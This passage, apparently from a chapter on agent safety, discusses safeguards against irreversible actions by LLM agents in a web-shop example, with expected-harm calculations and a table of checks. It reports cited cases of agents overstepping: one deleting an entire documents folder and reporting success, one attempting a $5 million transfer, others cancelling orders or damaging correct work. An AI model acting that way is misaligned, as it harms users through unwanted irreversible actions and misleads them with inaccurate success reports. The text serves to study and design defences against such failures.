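Zhao and colleagues take the high safety score with unrelated text as a sign that agents don't use the content of forecasts faithfully. But the check still blocked actions based on the original verdict in that condition, so it would have protected the agent even if the agent ignored the text. The large fall in task completion suggests that the agent did use the explanation, mainly to find an acceptable alternative.

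### Safeguards for irreversible actions

When WorldEvolver hides a forecast, the agent writes its action again and takes it. If it first planned to click "Cancel", it will probably still click "Cancel". If the action is irreversible, an agent that doubts the forecast should do something else first.

How much doubt is acceptable depends on the possible harm. Let $r$ be the chance that an action does harm, $L$ the size of that harm and $c$ the cost of a check that would prevent it. The check is worthwhile if

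$c < rL$.

Suppose the web-shop agent is 95% sure that "Cancel" opens a confirmation page naming the item. There is a 5% chance that it cancels an order immediately, and half the time that would be the wrong order, so the chance of a wrong cancellation, $r$, is 2.5%. If cancelling the kettle is as bad as 100 extra page loads, the expected harm equals 2.5 page loads. Opening "Details" takes only one page load, so the agent should open it first even if its 95% confidence is justified. If that confidence is inflated, the case for opening "Details" first is stronger.

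The agent has several kinds of check available:

| Safeguard | In the web shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check the preconditions | Confirm that the "Cancel" button works | It works for both orders |
| Make a dry run | Click "Cancel" in a copy of the shop | The customer's agent has no copy |
| Seek information | Open "Details" and read the item's name | The page might not name it |
| Ask a person | Ask the customer for the lamp's order number | It interrupts the customer |
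| Decline to act | Leave both orders alone and explain why | The customer still has the unwanted order |

A precondition check replaces a forecast with fixed rules about which actions are valid. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested one on 9,930 terminal commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Checking only the syntax and whether the program existed caught half of all errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from checking a command's options against help text, which was sometimes incomplete.

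Even a 10% false-alarm rate can cause many interruptions. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands are invalid, the full check would catch about 48 and also flag 95 valid ones, so about two out of three warnings would be false. These checks would help with actions that can't take effect, which language models often forecast as successes, but not with valid commands that do the wrong thing.

A dry run shows what an action really does, but only in a copy of the environment and only for that action. An action that is safe by itself can still lead to a later violation. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, agents that used real dry runs were no safer than agents that used ordinary forecasts, and they completed fewer tasks. Dry runs are most useful when the agent can copy everything the action will affect, such as a folder of files.

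Agents often have a way to get more information and don't use it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents with a tool that showed only part of the relevant records. In 63% of the attempts in which Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned another matching record in its final message, after the cancellation. The web-shop agent would make the same mistake if it clicked "Cancel" and then told the customer about a second order.

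The same study found that some agents ask questions when the records already contain the answer. In the web shop, the agent should open "Details" before it interrupts the customer. Suppose a question is as inconvenient for the customer as 20 page loads. If the details page doesn't name the item and the agent expects an immediate cancellation, the chance of harm is 50% and the expected harm equals 50 page loads, so asking is worthwhile.

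An agent sometimes needs to ask the user before acting, even when its forecast is correct. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a request that began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything and reported success. Another agent attempted a $5 million transfer that failed only because the account didn't have enough money. An accurate forecast would have predicted the deletion or the transfer, but not whether the user wanted it.

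*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents should be able to decline when they lack the information to act safely. An early irreversible action can rule out later corrections, and an agent that proceeds silently leaves no record of the assumption it made. If the agent explains why it is declining, the customer can supply the missing fact.

A program can enforce these precautions without relying on the agent's judgement. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One safeguard blocked every destructive action until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The safeguard reduced this damage by about 72% in tests with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, even though the agents still often accepted the false accusation.

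In the web shop, a similar program could block "Cancel" until either the agent had opened a page showing that the order was for the lamp or the customer had confirmed the order number. The block would apply whether or not the agent forecast a confirmation page. The program would still need a way to identify the button as destructive, and the label "Cancel" isn't enough for that.
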